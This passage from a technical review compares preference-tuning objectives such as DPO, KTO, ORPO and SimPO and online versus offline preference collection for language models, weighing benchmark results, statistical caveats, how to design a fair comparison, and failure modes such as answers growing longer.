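On the 8B model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on all three measures. The same was true of Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, though some gaps were small. For example, SimPO's LC win rate on Mistral 7B was only 0.6 points above Cal-DPO's.

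Gorbatovski and colleagues tested how often a difference this large between pairwise and pointwise losses would arise if the labels were assigned at random. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight losses "pairwise" and the other four "pointwise". On the 8B model, the true labelling gave the largest difference of all 70 on every measure, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest this test can give. At 3B, the p-value was also 0.014 for the raw win rate and Arena-Hard, but 0.057 for the LC win rate and 0.44 for MT-Bench.

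This test takes the eight scores as given, so it doesn't allow for variation between training runs or prompts. The measures also rate the same eight models, so they don't confirm each other independently. The search may also have been too narrow, because on the 8B model DPO and IPO did best at the highest learning rate tried, and APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest. A wider search could raise any of these scores, but the best pointwise loss would need another 3.6 points to match the worst pairwise one.

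Better evidence comes from comparisons that change only the form of the loss. Without their SFT terms, ORPO and ASFT both score an answer by β times its log-odds. ORPO's loss uses the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, while ASFT's uses each score separately. With 8B models, ORPO led by 7.4 points, but with 3B models the two were level.

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran similar matched tests on mathematics, using Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They put two further scoring formulas into both a pairwise and a pointwise loss, and the pairwise version averaged higher in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. Among the eight main losses, the pairwise group averaged 29.7% over six mathematics tests at 7B, and the pointwise group 28.8%. At 14B, the averages were 32.3% and 30.8%. These tests have checkable answers, so a judge's taste in style cannot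 explain the gap.

The choice of loss made little difference on an easier task. The 3B model was trained to summarise forum posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries of 500 posts with reference summaries. After SFT alone, the model's summaries won 35.6% of comparisons. Seven of the eight losses raised this to between 90.2% and 92.6%, and ASFT raised it to 87.2%. APO-Zero, a pointwise loss, scored highest, but the standard error with 500 posts is about 1.3 points.

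### Why might a pointwise loss fall behind?

Raising or lowering both answers' scores by the same amount changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. Suppose the chosen answer has a score of 3 and the rejected answer a score of 1. The pairwise logistic loss depends only on the gap of 2 and equals 0.13. ASFT's preference loss is −log σ(r_c) − log σ(−r_r), where r_c and r_r are the two scores, and it equals 1.36. Lowering both scores by 2 leaves the ranking and the pairwise loss unchanged but cuts ASFT's loss to 0.63. ASFT therefore trains the model to lower both scores, even though the model already ranks the pair correctly.

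Gorbatovski and colleagues call a prompt's average score its bias. They argue that pointwise training uses some of the model's capacity to remove this bias, leaving less for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. On an easy task the model has enough capacity for both, and on a very hard task it has too little to do either well, so the difference between pointwise and pairwise training should appear at intermediate difficulty.

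In a test of the idea, tiny networks with one to eight hidden units learned to rank pairs of artificial answers. One version of the data added 0.9 to both scores for about half the prompts. Over 1,000 runs, all the losses were equally accurate without this bias. With it, the two groups overlapped at one hidden unit, separated clearly at three, and came together again above four. In the real 8B models, differences between prompts accounted for more of the variation in scores after pairwise training, as the theory predicts, but the pattern was mixed at 3B.

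The explanation fits the results but is hard to refute, because nobody measured difficulty independently. The 3B model showed little difference between the groups on general chat or summarisation, which Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute to chat being too hard for the model and summarisation being too easy. A clearer test would be to train larger models on the same data, where the gap should shrink again if the explanation is right. They did not test chat models above 8B, and on mathematics the gap was still growing at 14B.

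### What does the SFT stage contribute?

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the original one-stage versions of ORPO and ASFT with two-stage versions on Llama 3.1 8B. They used UltraFeedback for both stages and left β at 1. The figures are length-controlled (LC) win rates.

| Procedure | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, starting from the base model | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| SFT, then the full loss with its SFT term | 13.4% | 11.4% |
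| SFT, then the preference term alone | 24.1% | 16.4% |

Adding a separate SFT stage did not improve ORPO by itself. ORPO improved only when the second stage dropped the SFT term, which brought it level with DPO (23.4%). However, the second-stage runs used learning rates roughly ten times lower than the one-stage runs, and such low rates may not suit a loss that includes an SFT term.

The SFT stage can be short. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated it with between 1% and 100% of UltraChat's 208,000 dialogues, then applied each preference loss with the settings that had worked best before. With about 10% of the dialogues, the losses reached at least 95% of their full-data score. With 5% or less, DPO and IPO did best. The researchers note that both use a reference model, but that can't be the whole reason, because three of the pointwise losses use one too.

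Some objectives depend on SFT more than others. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO, with and without SFT on UltraChat. Without SFT, DPO and IPO scored below the plain SFT model on MT-Bench, while KTO and CPO roughly matched it. This agrees with the KTO developers' finding that models trained with DPO alone rambled.

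Skipping SFT improved scores on some tests that don't measure conversation. On MMLU, DPO scored 63.1% without SFT and 59.9% with it, and the other three objectives also did better without it. All except IPO also did better without SFT on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Training on UltraChat seems to teach the model to hold a conversation but lower its scores on other tests, so the value of SFT depends on what the developer measures.

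### Twenty variants, and a ranking that reversed

Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K problems, using preference pairs built from the models' own answers. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li compared 20 versions of DPO, with five seeds for each. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO had the highest average, at 53.9%, but after correction for multiple comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from plain DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse.

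Li also tested a smaller group of methods on models of four sizes. Answers must follow the required format to count in the first four columns, but not in the last.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, flexible format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% | – |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
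| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SimPO ranked last at the three smaller sizes but first at 7B. SFT ranked first at 1.5B and 3B but last at 7B. Li concludes that rankings on small models don't predict rankings on larger ones.

The seeding bug makes these results less reliable. In the comparison of 20 variants, 12 finished with identical training loss for all five seeds, so their five runs were not independent. Their reported accuracies still vary between seeds, which is puzzling because the answers involve no random sampling and identical models should therefore give identical answers. After fixing the bug, Li reran five methods at 1.5B and a few runs at 3B, but not the 20-variant comparison or the 7B models. The reruns confirmed SimPO's deficit at 1.5B. At 7B, the two seeds gave identical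 scores for SFT, DPO and SimPO, so each of those results is in effect a single run.

### Does the reversal come from the loss or the tuning?

SimPO ranks first at 7B only under strict scoring. Under flexible scoring it ranks fourth of the five, four points behind DPO. Li interprets SimPO's higher strict score as a sign of exceptionally good formatting, but a correct, well-formatted answer ought to pass both rules. SimPO's strict score is 4.9 points above its flexible one, which suggests that the flexible rule sometimes extracted a different number, perhaps from text the model wrote after its answer. Even under strict scoring, SimPO leads DPO by only 2.0 points on 1,319 problems, and the standard error of that gap is about 1.4 points if the two models' results are unrelated.

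Formatting also largely determines the 3B results. Before training, the model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one. In the original runs, SFT and DPO raised the strict score but lowered the flexible score to 44.3% and 42.9% respectively, so whether training helped or did serious harm depends on the scoring rule.

SimPO's poor results on small models may come from its low β of 0.1. Li says the 20 variants used their published defaults, but this β combined with a γ of 0.5 sets an extreme margin. The chosen answer's average log-probability per token has to exceed the rejected answer's by γ/β, or 5, so its typical token must be e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the rejected answer's. SimPO's developers recommend a ratio of 0.5, which lowers the factor to 1.6. Under Li's settings, pairs that the model already separates well still get almost as strong a training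 signal as other pairs.

In their mathematics experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues searched for SimPO's hyperparameters separately. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the best β was 20, 200 times Li's value, and SimPO scored 78.9% on GSM8K, against 83.0% for DPO. At 14B, SimPO scored 85.9% and DPO 87.3%. Tuned SimPO was also close to DPO on the 3B Llama model, in both chat and summarisation. These experiments started from base models and used different training data, so they don't repeat Li's. Still, SimPO neither collapsed at 3B nor beat DPO on mathematics at 7B.

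The 7B models also used a different training method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights, whereas the main runs on smaller models updated every weight. Li tried both methods at 3B and found little difference, so attributes the reversal to model size. SimPO scored exactly 6.90% with both methods, an unexplained coincidence. Li did not have the hardware to train all the weights at 7B.

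SimPO's rise from last to first is therefore weak evidence about its loss function. A search over β and γ at both 1.5B and 7B, on Li's own data, would show whether the loss function explains the rise. SFT's decline looks more reliable, because SFT is the best of the five at 1.5B and the worst at 7B under either scoring rule. One possible reason is that the 7B model could already solve most of the problems and had little to learn from the example solutions.

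Li also reports that differences between methods nearly vanish on other tasks. At 1.5B parameters, the scores of five methods span 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. A reinforcement learning method, one of the five, had the highest GSM8K score. MATH has 5,000 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is too large to rank the methods reliably. On three tests of general reasoning, every method's average was within 0.3 points of the untrained model's.

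The simplest explanation is that training on GSM8K alone barely affected anything else. The choice of loss may still matter for hard mathematics. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on a broader set of mathematics problems, their eight losses scored between 45.9% and 50.1% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 36.7% for SFT.

### Two broader comparisons

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) did more than 3,500 training runs with 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. They tuned three settings for each algorithm, with three values per setting. The table shows how often some of the trained models beat the SFT model on 200 prompts, as judged by a 7-billion-parameter model.

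| Method | Summarisation | Helpful and harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |

In dialogue, IPO did no better than SFT, although the abstract lists it among the consistently top-performing algorithms. It scored 18 points below DPO, a gap too large to be explained by the choice of 200 prompts.

DPO had an advantage in this comparison because it collected new preferences during training, so the table doesn't show how DPO performs on fixed data. The settings are also hard to relate to the standard losses. For summarisation with the learned reward model, the best reported β for DPO was 0. In the usual formula, this would make the loss constant and the model would learn nothing, so β must mean something different in this implementation.

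The judge was about 70% accurate. If its errors were random, even a model that always gave the better answer would win only about 70% of the time. GRPO's 75% win rate could be due to sampling error, but the judge may also have been more accurate on these pairs, or its mistakes may have favoured trained models.

Saeidi and colleagues conclude that KTO consistently outperforms the other objectives. Their own results for an instruction-tuned Mistral model are less clear:

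| Method | MT-Bench | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average of seven reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.47 | 37.7% | 49.5% | 69.3% |
| DPO | 7.51 | 33.6% | 68.2% | 70.3% |
| IPO | 7.60 | 38.1% | 67.0% | 70.3% |
| KTO | 7.51 | 38.3% | 67.0% | 70.6% |
| CPO | 7.08 | 38.5% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

KTO leads only on the reasoning average, by 0.3 points. According to the text, it also has the best MT-Bench score, but IPO's score is the highest in the table. KTO did better in the experiments that began with SFT, leading on MT-Bench and most of the academic tests. As Gorbatovski and colleagues point out, this comparison kept β fixed, so part of KTO's lead may come from a β value that happened to suit it.

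Starting from the SFT model, all four objectives scored highest on MT-Bench when trained on between 1,000 and 10,000 of the 63,000 available pairs. Comparisons that train every method on the full data set could therefore rank a method whose score falls less with extra training above one with a higher best score.

### Performance on a new kind of task

A model tuned on preferences from one domain may have to work in another. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. In one experiment, the models learned from preferences about summaries of forum posts and then summarised news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with a human-written one.

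The table gives Llama's win rates when the SFT stage included both domains but the preferences covered only forum posts.

| Method | Forum posts | News articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 61.6% | 57.3% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 87.7% | 68.5% | 19.2 |
| KTO | 60.9% | 55.4% | 5.5 |
| ORPO | 60.8% | 57.0% | 3.7 |
| PPO | 62.5% | 58.1% | 4.4 |
| GRPO | 67.9% | 60.7% | 7.2 |

Karouzos and colleagues interpret a large difference between domains as over-specialisation. By that measure DPO is the worst method here, yet it also has the highest win rate on news articles. Only part of its gain on forum posts carried over to news articles, but that part was larger than any other method's whole gain.

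DPO may transfer less well when SFT covers only forum posts. Karouzos and colleagues report that its win rate then fell from 89.9% on forum posts to 58.1% on news, while GRPO's fell from 62.6% to 58.8%. However, their main results appear to list those DPO figures under training without SFT, and to list 85.2% and 38.3% for DPO after SFT on forum posts. If so, GRPO's advantage on news is about 20 points instead of less than one.

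The ranking changed with the task. When models trained on engineering questions answered cooking questions, most differences between domains were small. On safety, KTO did better than DPO when OLMo was trained on preferences for cybercrime prompts straight after pretraining. An automated filter passed 76.5% of the KTO model's answers to prompts about violence and physical harm, and 58.1% of the DPO model's.

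Preference training also made the answers less varied. Karouzos and colleagues compared 16 summaries of each text and computed one minus their average similarity, so a higher value means more varied content. After source-domain training, the value was 0.46 for SFT, 0.32 for ORPO and 0.24 for DPO. ORPO's developers, however, found that DPO gave more varied answers than ORPO when they sampled several answers per prompt from a smaller model. The order may therefore differ for other models and tasks.

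The data mattered more than the objective. In another set of runs, the chosen answers were news summaries written by a larger teacher model, and the rejected answers were the original reference summaries. Llama's win rate on news rose to 83.4% with SFT on the teacher's summaries alone, 83.0% with KTO, 82.4% with ORPO and 78.5% with DPO. Training on a tenth of the teacher's data worked nearly as well.

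These high win rates came with repetitive writing. The variety score fell to between 0.07 and 0.08 for the offline objectives. About 10% of the summaries followed one template, with phrases such as "The article discusses" and "The article also recommends", compared with about 0.2% of human summaries. The judge looked at one summary at a time, so it could not detect the repetition.

### Where the studies agree and clash

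| Question | Findings | Likely reasons for differences |
|---|---|---|
| Do pairwise losses beat pointwise ones? | Gorbatovski and colleagues: yes at 7–8B, unclear at 3B. Li: no clear split at 1.5B. | Model size; Li did not tune each loss. |
| Is KTO better than DPO? | Saeidi and colleagues: yes after SFT. Spangher and colleagues: 10–12 points worse. Karouzos and colleagues: worse on summaries, better in one safety test. | Fixed β in the first study, fresh data for DPO in the second, different tasks in the third. |
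| Is IPO as good as DPO? | Gorbatovski and colleagues: about level. Spangher and colleagues: level on summaries, 18 points worse in dialogue. | An unusual β and fresh data for DPO in the second study. |
| Is ORPO as good as DPO? | Gorbatovski and colleagues: yes, without its SFT term. Karouzos and colleagues: 11 points worse on news. | The second study kept the SFT term. |
| Is SimPO as good as DPO? | Gorbatovski and colleagues: about level on chat. Li: far worse at 1.5B, slightly better at 7B. | Li's β and margin; strict answer format. |
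| Does SFT beforehand help? | Gorbatovski and colleagues: yes, on chat. Saeidi and colleagues: DPO and IPO need it for chat, but it lowers knowledge scores. | Conversation and knowledge tests reward different things. |

The conflicting results for ORPO can be reconciled. Karouzos and colleagues ran SFT first and then used ORPO's full loss, the combination that did badly in the experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues. Li's version also included the SFT term but had the highest average of the 20 variants. On that task and at that size, SFT beat every other offline method in the main comparison, so a loss that includes imitation could be expected to do well.

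None of these comparisons both tunes each loss separately and repeats training at its best setting. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched widely but ran each setting once, while Li repeated runs without tuning each loss. Repeating the best settings would take far less compute than the search, which used about 651 GPU-days. At three to six hours per run on eight GPUs, four more runs of each of the eight losses on one model would take about 32 to 64 GPU-days.

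## What changes when preferences are collected during training?

Collecting fresh preferences during training usually improves a model more than changing the loss does, but the reason is less clear. The model gets feedback on the answers it currently writes, and that feedback comes from a separate annotator, which may judge answers better than DPO's implicit reward can.

### How fixed data go stale

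*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two mismatches between a data set and the model in training. The first exists from the start if another model wrote the data set's answers, and developers can reduce it by running SFT on those answers. The second grows as training changes the model, so SFT beforehand can't prevent it.

Suppose a model initially gives each of two answers 10% of the time, but after some training gives them only 1% of the time combined. Further training on that pair mainly changes how often the model gives one relative to the other. The other 99% of its output may contain faults that the existing pairs don't cover, and new pairs sampled from the current model would come mostly from that 99%.

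### Online feedback from a language model

Guo and colleagues had the current version of the model they were training, PaLM 2-XS, write two answers to each prompt. They used a larger model, PaLM 2-L, to pick the better answer, then updated PaLM 2-XS immediately. Human raters compared summaries of forum posts from models trained with online and offline versions of three losses, scoring each summary's quality out of five.

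| Loss | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred | Online quality | Offline quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 | 3.23 |

The gaps are large, but the experiment changed both the answers and the annotator, because the offline models learned from the data set's human labels and the online models from PaLM 2-L's. With PaLM 2-L as the annotator, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82% of comparisons judged by Gemini Pro. That fell to 47% with the smaller PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS, so fresh answers did not make up for a weak annotator.

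### Why do fresh answers help?

The advantage of online training is harder to explain when online and offline training start from the same labels. Online training uses those labels to fit a preference model, which then labels new answers. The new labels can't add information about what people prefer.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that online training outperformed offline training even when both started from the same preference labels. A preference model with 11 billion parameters served as the ground truth and relabelled four public data sets. Offline training applied the IPO loss directly to those labels. Online training used them to fit a preference model with 0.77 billion parameters, which then labelled new pairs of responses for the same loss. At a given KL distance from the SFT model, the online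 models generally had higher win rates, and their peak win rates were higher on all four data sets. Only the offline runs benefited from a search over settings.

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better simply because it covers more answers. They saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new model on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run, but the shuffled pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on data from Chatbot Arena. Slight shuffling did no harm, so the pairs only need to roughly match the model's current stage of training.

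Training offline on better answers didn't close the gap either. When both answers in every pair came from the finished online model, offline training produced a model only slightly better than the SFT model and far worse than the answers it was trained on. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model, where training starts. The gap narrowed slowly as models got larger, but was still there at 11 billion parameters.

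These results favour on-policy sampling as the explanation. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) objects that this leaves the mechanism unexplained, since the labels on the new answers are only a reward model's predictions. It argues that judging a summary is easier than writing one, so a reward model learns more from the same labels than a language model trained on them directly, and that online training then narrows the search to language models that do well under that simpler reward.

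Their experiments used DPO for both versions, with the same SFT model, labels, settings and number of updates. The online version sampled 25 answers per prompt and trained on the ones the reward model ranked best and worst. It led by 10 to 12 points over a range of data set sizes. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely raised its win rate, which suggests that its lead did not come from the quantity of new pairs.

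If the theory is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, online training added only about one point. It added nothing when the preferences came from ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. Both results have other possible explanations. Two-word answers leave little room for the model to drift from its data, and a reward model that can't see the reference summary may predict ROUGE-L too poorly to provide useful preference labels.

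Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested whether a separate preference model helps even without fresh answers. They trained one from the same SFT model and data as DPO. It predicted preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, including on newly generated answers. Their method, DP3O, keeps the original pairs but blends each label with the preference model's probability. The loss has the same form as conservative DPO (cDPO) but uses a separate probability for each pair instead of a fixed error rate.

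Zhang and colleagues report that DP3O achieves results comparable to those of iterative DPO in about 42% less training time. Some of the gain may have a simpler cause, which is that DP3O, like cDPO, has a finite target even when labels are one-sided.

The evidence is most consistent with online training's advantage having two sources, a separate preference model and answers close to what the model currently writes. The preference model can't be the whole explanation, because one labelled every pair in the shuffling experiment and offline training still fell short. The balance between the two may also change during training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) reports that models benefit more from varied pairs early in preference training and from high-quality pairs later.

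### How fresh must the data be?

In semi-online training, the model that generates the answers is updated only once every s training steps. Training is fully online when s = 1 and offline when the generator never changes. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several values of s on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, alongside the reinforcement learning method GRPO.

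A program checked the mathematics answers. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the chat answers, and DPO trained on the best and worst of these. The AlpacaEval 2 columns give length-controlled (LC) win rates. The column headings in the paper's main chat table appear to be in the wrong order, so the labels here follow a later table in the paper.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
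|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 78.7% | 58.5% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

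On mathematics, updating the generator every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. This agrees with the finding that a little shuffling is harmless. Updating less often also saves time, because many machines can generate answers in parallel between updates. On chat, updating every 100 steps was unstable. There were only 1,000 chat prompts, so 100 steps meant about three passes through the whole set.

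It is hard to tell whether online DPO or GRPO performs better. The difference between their MATH-500 scores is within the margin of error, and which one scores higher on chat depends on the benchmark. The published margins of error for mathematics don't include variation between training runs.

Even one additional round of labelling can help. *BPO* (2024) reports that it raised the win rate on forum-post summaries from 72.0% to 80.2%. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise that takes fewer resources, in which developers generate one batch of answers from the current model before training and mix it with older data.

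### Does the choice of loss matter less?

The human ratings above suggest that the choice of loss matters less when preferences are collected during training. Average quality varied by 0.53 points across the three losses offline and by 0.11 points online. However, the raters compared each online model with its own offline version, not with models trained with other losses. Each loss also used a single value of β from preliminary experiments, so IPO's low offline score may partly reflect that value.

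One plausible reason the losses converge is that the annotator can reject bad answers that training has made more likely. A pairwise loss can make both answers in a pair less likely, which raises the probability of others. Offline training does not check those other answers, but with fresh data the model soon generates them for the annotator to judge. In the mathematics runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, the chosen answers did not become much less likely, and adding an SFT term brought no benefit. Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one made no substantial difference, and neither did adding the GRPO loss to DPO's.

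Li estimates that training online adds about 9 points on GSM8K and changing the loss adds about 1. But the 9-point gap is between offline DPO (49.1%) and SGRPO (58.0%), an online variant of GRPO, which differ in both loss and data. SFT reached 54.4% without any data collected during training. Two other GRPO variants scored 39.6% and 5.2% at an earlier checkpoint, which shows that online training can still fail with a poor loss.

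The loss can also affect how much freshness matters. When Tang and colleagues used a loss that trains the model only to imitate the better answer of each pair, shuffled online data worked about as well as real online training. In theory, the losses should differ more when preferences form cycles, because DPO assumes that answers have scores, while *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* shows that online IPO aims for the equilibrium of a preference game. None of these experiments tested cyclic preferences.

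The choice among well-tuned pairwise losses probably matters less online than offline for ordinary chat and mathematics. The evidence covers only a few losses, and no study has repeated a wide search over each loss's settings with fresh data.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Iterative methods differ in many ways besides the loss, and several of these can change a result by more than the loss does.

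- Prompts: if one method gets new prompts in each round, its rival should get the same ones in the same rounds.
- Annotator: the results with PaLM 2 show that its size alone can reverse which method wins.
- Labels: Guo and colleagues saw clear changes in behaviour after about 2,000 steps. At 128 pairs per step, that is 256,000 labels.
- Rounds and updates: a method with more rounds learns from fresher answers, and one with more updates may simply have trained for longer.
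- Reference model: some methods keep the original throughout, while others replace it after each round.
- Checkpoint: offline DPO's win rate in the PaLM 2 experiments fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising. Comparing only the final models would have exaggerated the gap, so every method needs the same rule for choosing a checkpoint.

The effect of replacing the reference model is easy to calculate. If the rewards stay the same and each round reaches its optimum, every round multiplies an answer's probability by e^(r/β) before rescaling. After three rounds,

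π₃(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(3r(y)/β).

One round with a penalty of β/3 would give the same model. Two methods with the same β therefore have very different effective penalties if only one replaces its reference model.

The number of answers sampled per prompt needs the same care. Suppose method A samples two answers to each of 10,000 prompts and collects a preference between them, while method B samples eight and trains on the best and worst. The last row assumes that answer scores follow a normal distribution.

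| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers generated | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Scores, if a reward model rates each answer | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Comparisons, if the annotator judges pairs | 10,000 | 100,000 to 280,000 |
| Training pairs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average score gap within a pair, in standard deviations | 1.13 | 2.85 |

The two methods use the same number of prompts and training pairs, but B generates four times as many answers. Finding the best and worst of eight takes at least 10 comparisons per prompt, and comparing every pair takes 28. B also trains on pairs that are about two and a half times as far apart, and because it chooses extremes, it includes more of the answers that the annotator most overrates or underrates.

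A fair test would run both losses on the same pairs. If the sampling scheme is part of the proposed method, the test should also include a version of A with an equal budget. For a budget of 80,000 answers, that version could use two answers to each of 40,000 prompts, or form four pairs from eight answers to each of the original prompts. With human annotators, the number of comparisons is the natural measure of the budget. With a reward model, generating the answers usually takes more compute than scoring them.

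A score carries more information than a preference between two answers, so the two kinds of label shouldn't be counted as equal. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) trains on the annotator's scores because they carry more information.

### What goes wrong over many rounds

Answers tend to grow longer, as they did with DNO. In the chat experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, the online and semi-online models learned to exploit the reward model's bias towards longer answers. The researchers therefore chose the checkpoint by a length-adjusted reward, which limits the problem but does not change the training signal.

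Guo and colleagues changed the feedback by telling the annotator to prefer shorter answers. Answers on the helpfulness task fell from an average of about 120 tokens to 90, or to 40 when the instruction asked for very short ones. Human quality ratings also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26 respectively, though all three were above the SFT model's 3.19.

On mathematics, the opposite problem arose. Short answers were more often correct at the start of training. With a fixed reference model, online DPO drifted towards excessively short answers, and its reward fell. Updating the reference model along with the generator prevented this. For SPPO, however, a penalty tied to the original reference model improved results, so neither fixing nor updating the reference model is always safer.

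Fresh data can also make a model's output less varied. Lanchantin and colleagues measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when the model nearly always favours one token. In mathematics training, entropy fell substantially in every online and semi-online run, with both DPO and GRPO. It stayed level in the offline run, but it was measured there on answers from the unchanged starting model, so the measurement could not have detected a fall. Chat training reduced entropy less. Adding a reward for entropy, tested at four strengths, did not reliably keep it stable.

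The annotator can become less reliable as the model changes. Tang and colleagues found that their preference model agreed with the ground truth less and less often during online training, which helps explain over-optimisation. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) warns that a weak annotator may give poor results online unless developers keep updating it. A general language model can also serve as the annotator. Online DPO with a fixed reward model won less than 30% of comparisons against online DPO that took its labels directly from PaLM 2-L.

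Training towards one annotator's tastes can also damage other skills. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered Llama's MATH-500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Mixing chat and mathematics prompts in every batch instead raised the score to 57.3%, close to the 58.7% from mathematics alone. The mixed run also had a higher LC win rate with GPT-4o as judge, 65.6% against 62.8% for chat alone, though this may be because it used 50,000 chat prompts instead of 1,000. When chat and mathematics were trained in separate stages, MATH-500 ended at 54.7% with mathematics last and 33.3% with chat last.
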